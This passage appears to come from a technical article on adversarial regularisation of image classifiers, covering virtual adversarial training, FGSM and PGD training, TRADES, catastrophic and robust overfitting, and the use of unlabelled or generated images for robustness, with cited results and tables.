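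At p = 0.5 the approximate penalty is ½ × 0.04 × 6.25 = 0.125. The perturbation (0.12, 0.16) raises the score by exactly 1 and the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, and the exact KL divergence is 0.120. The same calculation for inputs further from the decision boundary, the line where p = 0.5, gives smaller penalties:

| Probability p | Distance from boundary | Approximate penalty | Exact KL, towards boundary | Exact KL, away from boundary |
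|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.080 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.018 |

With the same weights, the penalty for an input on the boundary is about five times the penalty for one at p = 0.95. Moving the boundary from a region with many training inputs to an empty one therefore lowers the average penalty, which is almost zero when the boundary is far from every training input. The individual training steps have the same effect. For an input at p = 0.95, the worst perturbation points towards the boundary and lowers the probability to 0.875. Step 6 then raises the probability at the perturbed point, which moves the boundary away from the input.

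Miyato and colleagues demonstrated virtual adversarial training with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. After ten updates, the decision boundary of a small network still ran through the clusters of points, and the penalty was high along it. As training continued, the boundary moved off the points, and the network gave each cluster the label of the labelled points nearby.

The quadratic approximation gives δ and −δ the same value, but in this example, at p = 0.95, the exact divergence is nearly twice as large towards the boundary as away from it. Power iteration finds the axis, and the random start determines whether it returns δ or −δ. Shadow's documentation calls the wrong choice a flipped perturbation and notes that the original VAT code doesn't correct it. By default, Shadow computes the divergence for both and keeps the larger, which takes a little more computation.

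The approximation also worsens as ε grows. At p = 0.5 with ε = 1, it gives 3.125, while the exact divergence is 1.81, because the probability changes more slowly as it nears 1.

### How the penalty differs from weight decay and from ordinary adversarial training

For linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², Miyato and colleagues derived a VAT penalty of ε²‖w‖₂²/(2σ²), which has the same form as weight decay. For logistic regression they derived ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖₂², which is weight decay scaled by the model's uncertainty about each input. Weight decay depends on how the model is parameterised. If an engineer stored the cube root of each weight and cubed it before use, weight decay would penalise the stored numbers and lead to a different model. The VAT penalty would not change, because it depends only on the model's outputs.

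Ordinary adversarial training penalises wrong answers heavily, but the VAT penalty does not depend on whether the answer is right. It is the same whether the model gives the true class a probability of 0.05 or 0.95. The penalty therefore makes confident mistakes as stable as confident correct answers, and corrections must come from labelled inputs or from neighbouring inputs with better predictions.

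### Random perturbations instead of adversarial ones

With K = 0, the algorithm skips the search and uses a random direction of length ε. Miyato and colleagues called this random perturbation training and used it to test whether the adversarial direction matters. For n inputs, each squared component of a random perturbation averages ε²/n, so the expected penalty is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n}\sum_j \lambda_j .$$

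Random perturbation training thus penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, while VAT penalises the largest. In the two-input example, the sum and the largest eigenvalue are equal, and the random penalty at p = 0.5 is 0.0625, half the adversarial one. With one sensitive direction among the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the random penalty would be 784 times smaller than the adversarial one. A larger ε or α can compensate, and Miyato and colleagues searched values of ε up to 50 for random perturbations on MNIST, compared with 5 for VAT. But increasing ε or α doesn't concentrate the penalty on the direction where the model is most sensitive.

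Random perturbation training had higher test error than VAT in every benchmark where Miyato and colleagues ran both. One possible reason is that the random directions make the gradient of the penalty vary from one step to the next. On MNIST this variation, relative to the size of the gradient, reached three times that of VAT. Averaging over nine random perturbations should cut it by a factor of three. VAT still did better when Miyato and colleagues tried this, even though they gave random perturbation training its best value of α, which was 7, and left VAT at α = 1. Gradient noise is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, which supports the view that taking the maximum over perturbations matters in its own right.

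Miyato and colleagues found similar evidence in an earlier experiment, in 2015. They trained networks on 16 points from two artificial patterns, one of interlocking moons and one of circles, embedded in 100 dimensions. VAT and ordinary adversarial training drew sensible boundaries for both patterns, while random perturbation training did so only for the moons.

One power iteration proved to be enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, VAT had these test errors:

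| Power iterations K | Test error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.18% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 14.19% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 14.25% | 0.18 |

The differences are well within the variation between runs. Miyato and colleagues inferred that λ_1 must be much larger than λ_2 in these networks, and cautioned that other datasets and models might need more iterations. The limit of nine non-zero eigenvalues probably helps too, because a single multiplication by H removes every part of the random start that doesn't affect the output. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is at least 3,063 of 3,072 dimensions.

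### Choosing the radius and the weight

The user sets two hyperparameters in VAT, the radius ε and the weight α. For small ε, the penalty adds approximately ½αε²λ_1 to the objective, so doubling ε has the same effect as quadrupling α, and tuning one of them is enough. Miyato and colleagues kept α at 1 in all their main experiments and chose ε by accuracy on held-out images.

For larger ε, α and ε are no longer interchangeable, because α only scales the penalty, while ε also determines how far from each input the model must be stable. The commands in *vat tf* show that the best radius also depends on the data and on other training choices. With augmentation, which adds shifted or mirrored copies of the training images, ε falls from 10 to 8 for CIFAR-10 but rises from 2.5 to 3.5 for SVHN. The CIFAR-10 values cannot be compared directly with an L2 limit on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, because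 Miyato and colleagues first whitened the images, which removes the correlations between pixel values and changes their scale.

VAT assumes that an input and its near neighbours share a label. It belongs to a family of semi-supervised methods called consistency regularisation. *SuperCM* (2025) states the assumption as the family's common principle that predictions should stay stable under small perturbations that preserve the label. Other members, such as the Π-model, compare predictions under random augmentation or dropout. Qi and Luo (2019), in *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era*, describe the closely related aim of keeping the decision boundary out of regions where data are dense.

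When ε is too large, the assumption fails. The perturbation set around an image of one class then includes images of other classes, or unrecognisable images, and the penalty pushes the model towards the same prediction for all of them. Miyato and colleagues found that accuracy on SVHN and CIFAR-10 rose with ε up to a best value and then fell. Beyond that value, the altered images were far from natural ones, and training smoothed the model's output over inputs it would never receive. Even at the best value for CIFAR-10, the altered images were nearly unrecognisable. The derivation assumes a small ε, so it is hard to justify for a value that large. Power iteration still finds the direction in which the output starts to change fastest, but this need not be the direction of the largest change at distance ε.

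### When stable predictions spread the right labels

Training for stable predictions can spread wrong labels as well as right ones. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved that, under certain conditions, the right labels prevail over the wrong ones. They studied a new classifier that fits pseudo-labels, which are an earlier model's predictions on unlabelled inputs, while keeping its own prediction constant within a small distance r of each input. They noted that this consistency requirement corresponds to stability under adversarial examples, as in VAT.

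Two inputs count as neighbours if their surrounding regions of radius r overlap. The proof needs two assumptions about the data:

- Separation means that the true class rarely changes within distance r of an input. The share of inputs for which it does change is at most μ.
- Expansion means that any small set of inputs from one class has a neighbourhood, within that class, at least c times as probable as the set itself. A class that consisted of two disconnected islands would violate this, because the neighbourhood of one small island would be only the island.

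Suppose the earlier model mislabels a small patch of cat pictures as dogs. By expansion, the patch has many neighbours that are also cats, and most of them have correct pseudo-labels. A classifier with stable predictions must give the patch and its neighbours the same label. Choosing "cat" fits the pseudo-labels better than choosing "dog", because it contradicts only the few wrong ones. The classifier therefore corrects the mistakes without being given the true labels.

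The theorem requires c to exceed 3 and the pseudo-labels to be wrong on less than a third of every class. The error of the best classifier under their objective is then at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1} \times (\text{pseudo-label error}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu .$$

If c = 6, a tenth of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong and μ is 0.1%, the bound is 0.4 × 10% + 2.4 × 0.1%, or 4.24%. At c = 3 the first factor would equal 1, so the bound would not guarantee any improvement. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) reports another result with a similar starting condition. If the first pseudo-labels have an error below a fixed constant and there are enough unlabelled inputs, the error comes close to the best achievable.

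A second theorem of Wei and colleagues uses no labels. It assumes that every set containing up to half of a class expands by some factor c greater than 1. It also requires the classifier to use every class often enough, which rules out assigning every input to the same class. If each true class is also common enough relative to μ, the classifier recovers the classes with an error of at most 2μ or cμ/(c − 1), whichever is larger. It cannot learn the classes' names, because the data is unlabelled.

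Expansion is a property of all the images a class could contain. Images in the training set usually lie too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues analysed classes with Gaussian distributions in d dimensions. With d = 3,072, a radius of about 0.009 is enough for c = 1.5, while two random members of the same class are about 1.4 apart. The labels therefore spread through images outside the training set, and the theory depends on the network generalising to them from the training images. Wei and colleagues proved that the number of unlabelled examples needed for this stays manageable if a network can separate the true classes with a wide margin. To check expansion on realistic images, they searched the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbours much closer than any in a training set of 100,000 generated images.

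A larger r enlarges neighbourhoods, which raises c, but it also brings different classes within reach of each other, which raises μ. The bound is lowest at some intermediate radius, which agrees with Miyato and colleagues' finding that accuracy rose and then fell as they increased ε. However, the theorems assume a classifier that minimises its objective exactly, with the true worst case at every input and fixed pseudo-labels, so they do not cover VAT as it is used in practice. VAT estimates the worst case from one gradient and takes its targets from a model that is still changing, so an early mistake can become the target for later steps.

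## How multi-step adversarial training turns the penalty into a defence

Single-step training lowers the loss at one predictable point near each input. A network can achieve this without becoming robust, either by learning to recognise the perturbed images or by making its loss so curved that one large step misses the damaging perturbations. Multi-step training searches the perturbation set more thoroughly, which makes both shortcuts much harder, but it takes several times as much computation.

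### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained the image network Inception v3 on ImageNet with single-step adversarial examples. They altered 16 of the 32 images in each minibatch. They also drew a new radius of up to 16/255 for each image, because networks trained at one fixed radius became robust only at that radius.

When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network did better on the altered images than on the originals. This did not happen with a different single-step attack, which moves each image towards the class that the network considers least likely:

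| L∞ radius | FGSM | Step towards least likely class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| 2/255 | 86.2% | 72.8% |
| 4/255 | 87.6% | 73.1% |
| 8/255 | 88.7% | 73.4% |
| 16/255 | 87.0% | 72.0% |

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its alteration from the true label, so the pattern it adds to the image carries information about that label. A single step produces a simple, regular pattern, and they believe the network learned to recognise it. The effect vanished with the least-likely-class attack, which never uses the true label. It also vanished with multi-step attacks, which do use the true label, presumably because their alterations are more varied.

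The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels. At a radius of 0.3, it classified 79 of the 10,000 test digits correctly only when the attack had used the true label. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

Kurakin and colleagues recommended computing FGSM from the network's predicted label instead of the true one for testing, but the same substitution worked badly in training. At 8/255, a network trained that way classified 40.9% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 37.9% for a network without adversarial training. A network trained with the least-likely-class step classified 76.2% correctly.

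Even that network was not robust to stronger attacks. In the main experiment, the network trained with the least-likely-class step was 74.5% accurate at 8/255 under the single-step attack. When the attack took many small steps towards the least likely class, accuracy fell to 3.0%, barely higher than an ordinary network's 1.8%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples but did not succeed, and suggested that this might need much larger models.

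### Catastrophic overfitting

Some networks lose all their robustness partway through single-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. In their experiments, accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps, suddenly dropped to 0% even on the training images.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments at 8/255 show how much depends on where the single step starts and how long it is. The test attack took 50 steps from each of ten random starting points:

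| Training method | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with seven steps | not given | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Clean accuracy cannot be used to detect a loss of robustness, since the network with the highest clean accuracy has none. Measuring accuracy under PGD on a few training images takes little compute, and training can stop when that accuracy collapses. With this check, the network whose training attacks started from unaltered images kept an adversarial accuracy of 38.86%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended early.

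Wong and colleagues attributed the collapse to too little variety in the training perturbations. When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, so the network never trains on smaller changes. A random start followed by a step of ε produces changes of all sizes up to ε. A step of 2ε pushes every pixel to the edge of the perturbation set wherever it started, and the collapse returns.

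*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different reason. The random start makes the average alteration shorter, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. If the start is uniform and independent of the gradient's sign, a step of ε followed by clipping gives an alteration about 82% as long, in L2 norm, as one that changes every pixel by the full ε. A step of 1.25ε gives 89%, and a step of 2ε gives 100%.

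Both explanations fit the table, but the second also predicts problems at larger radii, where the approximation is less accurate. At a radius of 16/255, training with random starts reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for training with ten PGD steps.

Random starts mostly delay the collapse rather than prevent it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they delayed it from about the 20th pass through the CIFAR-10 training set to about the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a network trained without random starts but given a few batches of PGD training after each collapse. It recovered every time and ended up robust, while a network trained with random starts alone collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. This suggests that random starts help partly by letting a network recover from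 small collapses.

Wong and colleagues concluded that single-step training with random starts is as effective as PGD training. However, their CIFAR-10 results for the two methods differ by more than four percentage points when both use the same fast training techniques. The methods were nearly equal on small MNIST networks, where an exact solver proved 96.8% of test images safe at a radius of 0.1 after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

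### PGD training step by step

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximisation of their min-max objective. With an L∞ limit of ε, each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\bigl(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\bigr) ,$$

where α is the step size and Π_S returns the alteration to the perturbation set S. One round of training runs as follows.

1. For each image in the minibatch, draw a random starting alteration between −ε and ε for every pixel.
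2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the altered image.
3. Move each pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip each pixel's change to between −ε and ε, and its value to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until N steps are complete.
6. Holding the final alteration constant, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and update them.

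For example, with a radius of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel with a stored value of 100 might be moved to 105 by the random start (all on the scale from 0 to 255). Two steps upwards take it to 107 and then 109, which clipping reduces to 108. By then the other pixels have moved too, and the gradient at this pixel may have changed sign, in which case the next step takes it down to 106. FGSM can't make this correction because it uses only the gradient at its starting point.

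To see how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different alterations, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but their final losses were very similar and none was exceptionally high. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss, so a network trained against PGD should resist all such attacks.

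Later results weaken this conjecture. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) used an attack called MultiTargeted, which runs a separate gradient search towards each wrong class. Their strongest CIFAR-10 network was 61.10% accurate under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random starts, but 56.30% accurate under MultiTargeted. So even when many PGD runs end at similar losses, there may exist alterations that raise the loss more and that PGD rarely finds.

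PGD training still gave far more robustness than single-step training. Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks at 8/255, and their best MNIST network reached more than 89%. They found that robust classification needs much more network capacity than ordinary classification, which supports Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion about model size.

### What the extra steps cost

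Ordinary training takes one backpropagation per minibatch. N-step PGD training takes N for the attack and one more for the parameters, so seven-step training needs eight and single-step training needs two. Wong and colleagues measured times consistent with these counts, with one pass through CIFAR-10 taking 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with single-step FGSM.

Much of the original training time had other causes. The published PGD code took about 83 hours on their hardware. With half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, PGD training reached 45% adversarial accuracy in 17 minutes, and single-step training with random starts reached it in 6 minutes.

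"Free" adversarial training saves backpropagations instead, by using each one to update both the parameters and the alteration. It trains on the same minibatch several times in a row so that the alteration can improve. With the same fast techniques, it took as long as PGD to reach 45%, because it needed 80 passes through the data while PGD needed 10.

### Splitting robust error in two

PGD training puts all its weight on the altered image. In 2019, Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed TRADES, an objective that separates two ways of failing under attack. Write f(x) for the class that the model chooses. The model fails on an input if it already misclassifies the unaltered version, or if it classifies that version correctly but some permitted alteration changes the answer:

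$$\Pr[\text{wrong for some } \delta \in S] = \Pr[f(x) \neq y] + \Pr[f(x) = y,\; f(x+\delta) \neq y \text{ for some } \delta \in S] .$$

In the last event, the alteration moves the prediction away from f(x). Dropping the requirement that f(x) be correct can only make the event more likely, so

$$\Pr[\text{wrong for some } \delta \in S] \le \Pr[f(x) \neq y] + \Pr[f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \text{ for some } \delta \in S] .$$

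The second term on the right does not contain the label. It measures only how unstable the prediction is near the input.

Neither probability can guide training directly, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves every chosen class as it was, so the gradient is zero. TRADES replaces ordinary error with the cross-entropy loss and instability with the KL divergence between predictions:

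$$L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x,\theta)\,\|\,p(x+\delta,\theta)\bigr) .$$

The weight β sets how much ordinary accuracy to give up for stability. A common value is 6.

The split shows where a robust network's errors come from. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of unaltered test images, and attacks at 8/255 made it misclassify another 41.5%. For the published TRADES network, the figures were 15.1% and 29.5%. Its clean accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower, but attacks caused 12 points fewer errors.

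Part of that gain comes from the TRADES network's greater depth and shorter training schedule. Uesato and colleagues used the method of Mądry and colleagues to train a network of the same depth on a similar schedule. Its accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack was 47.10%, compared with 44.54% for the original network and 52.58% for TRADES, so these changes accounted for about a third of the eight-point difference.

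### The stability term is VAT's penalty

The stability term in TRADES is the smoothness penalty of virtual adversarial training with PGD as the inner maximisation. The two methods differ in how they search and in what they hold constant:

| | VAT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Usual perturbation set | L2 | L∞ |
| Search | Usually one power iteration | Usually ten PGD steps |
| Prediction at the unaltered input | Held constant | Trained along with the other |
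| Main purpose | Clean accuracy with few labels | Robust accuracy |

The gradient of the divergence is zero at the unaltered input, so PGD cannot start there. VAT solved this problem with power iteration, while TRADES starts its search at a small random alteration of the input. For their label-free training, Uesato and colleagues instead treated the model's predicted class as the label and ran an ordinary attack against it, which worked better in their experiments than maximising the divergence.

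*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the published formula for TRADES reverses the order of the two distributions used in the code. The formula in Zhang and colleagues' paper puts the altered prediction first, where it serves as the label. Their code puts the unaltered prediction first, as in the objective above and in VAT. For small changes the two orders give almost the same value, because they have the same curvature at the unaltered input, but for larger changes they can differ substantially. In the two-class example that introduced the KL divergence, the code's order gives 0.23 and the paper's gives 0.31. Anyone who implements the printed formula therefore trains on a different loss from the one used for the published results.

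### Robustness from unlabelled images

Since the stability term needs no labels, unlabelled images should improve it. Two groups tested this independently in 2019.

Uesato and colleagues called their approach unsupervised adversarial training. They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images and removed them from 32,000 others. They compared two ways of using the unlabelled images:

- With online targets, the model's current prediction serves as the target, as in VAT, and PGD finds the alteration.
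- With fixed targets, an ordinary classifier first learns from the labelled images and assigns a pseudo-label to every other image. PGD training then treats these pseudo-labels as true.

Combining the two worked best, reaching 54.1% adversarial accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Adversarial training reached 32.5% on the 4,000 labelled images alone and 55.5% with every label. The unlabelled images therefore provided about 94% of the gain that labelling them would have brought. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels and an L∞ radius of 0.01, the combination reached 84.4%, compared with 66.0% for the labelled images alone and 86.2% with every label.

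Fixed targets beat the purely supervised methods by 6.3 percentage points even when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Uesato and colleagues inferred that the unlabelled images mainly teach the model to keep its predictions stable, and that an image with a wrong pseudo-label can also do this. In ordinary training, by contrast, clean accuracy fell by almost one point for each additional point of error in the pseudo-labels.

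Carmon and colleagues kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 came. Their method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to pseudo-label the new ones, and then trains a second network on everything with the TRADES objective. At 8/255, they compared it with TRADES and with a network that learned from the same images and pseudo-labels by ordinary training:

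| Training method | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, 500,000 extra images | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row shows that more images are not enough by themselves. Without adversarial training, they gave the network no robustness.

In a separate experiment on SVHN at 4/255, Carmon and colleagues compared pseudo-labels with true labels. Training on the 73,000 labelled images in the core training set gave an adversarial accuracy of 75.3%. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and replacing the pseudo-labels with true ones raised it only to 86.4%. They found similar benefits for a version that trains with random noise and comes with a proof of robustness.

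The quality of the extra images matters more than the quality of their labels. Uesato and colleagues also took extra images from 80 Million Tiny Images. Their accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack was 53.35% with 200,000 extra images but only 48.99% with 500,000, which they attributed to the larger share of images outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues saw no comparable drop with 500,000 images, possibly because they selected them with a classifier trained to recognise and reject images outside those classes.

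### Why VAT fell behind

Both groups also adapted VAT to the L∞ attack, and in both studies it did worse than their own methods, but for different reasons.

Uesato and colleagues replaced VAT's power iteration, which suits an L2 limit, with one FGSM step of size ε. On CIFAR-10, this version scored 6.4 percentage points lower than the online-targets method, which uses the same loss but searches with ten PGD steps. On SVHN, where the radius was less than a third as large, the gap was 1.6 points. A weak inner maximisation explains this pattern well, because a single step misses more of the possible increase in loss when the radius is large.

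A weak attack cannot explain why VAT did worse than robust self-training in Carmon and colleagues' experiments, because their version of VAT already used PGD. With the same network and the same 500,000 extra images, VAT reached 56.5% robust accuracy and robust self-training reached 62.5%, while TRADES without extra images reached 55.4%. VAT and robust self-training used different targets. Robust self-training used fixed pseudo-labels from an ordinary classifier with a clean accuracy of 96.0%. VAT took its targets from the network being trained, whose clean accuracy was only 83.2% even at the end. Carmon and colleagues suggested that accurate, fixed targets give a better training signal, and that a network that never becomes accurate on clean images provides poor targets for its own training.

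They also tried to strengthen VAT by adding a term that rewards confident predictions on the unlabelled images, a standard addition in semi-supervised learning. On a smaller network, adversarial accuracy fell steadily as they increased the term's weight, from 53.6% without the term to 15.4% at a weight of 3.

Changing targets can also make training fail. Uesato and colleagues found that if they neither fixed the targets nor held the prediction at the unaltered input constant, the network learned to assign equal probability to every class for unlabelled images. This makes the stability penalty zero, but test accuracy was close to random guessing. They warned that this might be specific to their setup, and Carmon and colleagues saw no difference between training with and without that prediction held constant.

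### Why robust learning needs more data

The network of Mądry and colleagues resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 46% of the test images, so it struggled more to generalise than to fit the training data. Schmidt and colleagues offered a possible explanation in 2018 with a simple model in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. Both 2019 studies built on this work.

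In this model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the d input values is the label times a fixed mean plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ:

$$x = y\mu + \text{noise} .$$

The classifier multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of w·x. An attacker with an L∞ limit of ε can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, as in logistic regression. The two error rates are therefore

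$$\text{ordinary error} = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t.

With few examples, w consists mostly of noise. This noise does little harm to ordinary predictions, because it largely cancels out across thousands of weights in the sum w·x, while the small correct parts add up. But under attack the effects of all the weights add up, as in any linear unit, so every noisy weight gives the attacker extra influence.

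Suppose there are a million inputs, every entry of μ is 1, σ² is 1,000 and ε is 0.3. The formulas then give approximately these errors:

| Training examples | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 50 | below 0.01% | 75% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 2.5% |

With 50 examples, the classifier is almost perfect on unaltered inputs but less than 50% accurate under attack. Adding another 50 examples nearly eliminates this weakness.

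Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method avoids this gap. If n₀ examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most one third, robust learning needs ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The gap therefore widens as the input dimension d grows.

Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples do not need labels. A classifier trained on n₀ labelled examples guesses more than half of the other labels correctly. Averaging with these guesses shrinks the correct part of each weight without erasing it, and the noise still averages out. The number of examples required rises only by a constant factor. Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result with just one labelled example, for a slightly easier version of the problem.

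If only a fraction a of the unlabelled data belongs to the two classes and the rest is noise, the learner needs 1/a² times as many unlabelled inputs in total. When half is noise, it needs four times as many, which is consistent with the sensitivity to image selection on CIFAR-10.

The model is built so that an accurate and robust linear classifier exists, and the learner only has to find it. Nobody has shown that photographs have this property, so the theorem explains how more data could help, but it doesn't prove that enough data would close the gap on CIFAR-10.

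### Robust overfitting

When training data are limited, continuing to train can reduce robustness, whereas test accuracy in ordinary deep learning usually keeps improving or levels off late in training. When Carmon and colleagues ran TRADES on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, clean test accuracy rose slowly until the end, but adversarial accuracy peaked and then declined. The network from the best point of the run, as judged on held-out images, had an adversarial accuracy of 54.1%, close to that of the published TRADES network. The decline did not appear when they trained with the 500,000 extra images.

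Rice, Wong and Kolter named this effect robust overfitting in 2020 and found it across several datasets and perturbation sets. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and affects only test images, while adversarial accuracy on the training images keeps rising. They also found that early stopping gave PGD training almost all the gains reported for later objectives, including TRADES.

Uesato and colleagues had already noticed that a much shorter schedule improved PGD training by about three percentage points. Older comparisons are therefore hard to interpret, since a new objective may seem better only because its training stopped at a more favourable time.

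Data augmentation, a common remedy for ordinary overfitting, helped less than extra images did. Carmon and colleagues tested Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of distortions:

| Training data | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labelled images with standard shifts and flips | 47.5% |
| The same with Cutout | 51.2% |
| The same with AutoAugment | 47.4% |
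| Standard augmentation with 500,000 extra images | 62.5% |

Cutout's gain was smaller than the benefit of stopping at the right time.

### Generated data, larger models and scaling

Larger training sets need larger networks. When Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 images, a 34-layer network could not robustly fit even the training set. Increasing the depth to 106 layers raised adversarial accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack from 53.35% to 56.30%.

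Later researchers replaced web photographs with generated images, which are available in almost any quantity. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained on images from a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step, and used no outside photographs. Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied in 2024 how adversarial accuracy depends on model size, the amount of data and the quality of generated images. They found that earlier work had used computing power inefficiently, and their best network reached an adversarial accuracy of about 74%. According to their fitted curves, accuracy would rise slowly with further scaling and level off near 90%, so scaling alone would be an impractical way to improve it much further.

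A small test with human viewers suggested that people would also level off near 90%, because some perturbations within the radius change what the picture shows. If so, part of the remaining error arises because the allowed perturbations are too large for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The predicted ceiling is less certain than the measured accuracies, since it comes from extending the curves far beyond any network trained so far.

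Adversarial accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 has also risen. In 2020, Wong and colleagues reached 30.2% under PGD with a ResNet-50 and single-step training. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reached 56.1% under the stronger AutoAttack with a Swin Transformer and three-step training. Both the network design and the training changed between these results, so they do not show how much each contributed.

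## What adversarial regularisation does to accuracy on unaltered inputs

Adversarial regularisation has raised clean accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. Virtual adversarial training reduced test error on small image benchmarks, especially when labels were scarce, and related methods improved language models. Training image classifiers for robustness at a radius such as 8/255 usually lowers clean accuracy by several percentage points.

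### VAT's benchmark results

Miyato and colleagues first tested VAT with every MNIST label available. Their networks had four hidden layers and no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours:

| Training method | MNIST test error |
|---|---|
| No perturbations | 1.11% |
| Random perturbations | 0.84% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ limit | 0.79% |
| Adversarial training, L2 limit | 0.71% |
| VAT | 0.64% |

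On MNIST, virtual adversarial training (VAT) made 47 fewer errors per 10,000 digits than training without perturbations. It also did slightly better than adversarial training with the true labels, though it made only seven fewer errors than the L2 version. On CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, VAT cut the error rate from 6.67% to 5.81%, and random perturbations cut it to 6.30%. A better network design helped more, since a 190-layer DenseNet had already reached 3.46% without VAT.

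Choosing perturbations adversarially rather than at random helped most when labels were scarce. With 100 MNIST labels, the error was 1.36% for VAT and 6.81% for random perturbations. With 1,000 labels, the gap narrowed to 1.27% versus 1.58%. A method based on a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic images, had reached a lower error than VAT with 100 labels, at 0.93%.

On colour images, Miyato and colleagues combined VAT with augmentation and with entropy minimisation, which rewards confident predictions:

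| Training method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 14.18% | 5.77% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.15% | 4.28% |
| VAT with augmentation | 11.36% | 5.42% |
| VAT with both | 10.55% | 3.86% |

The error rates in the last row are lower than the best earlier results listed in the paper, which were 11.29% on CIFAR-10 and 4.42% on SVHN. However, the paper does not report how well the same networks did when trained on the labelled images alone, so these figures do not show how much VAT gained from the unlabelled ones.

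### What equal tuning changed

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, supplied the missing baseline. They used one network design, a Wide ResNet with 28 layers, for every method. An automatic search then tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each method, and the same number for training on labelled images alone:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
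|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labels | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

VAT had the lowest error of the single methods on CIFAR-10. On SVHN it tied with Mean Teacher, which takes its targets from a running average of the network's past weights.

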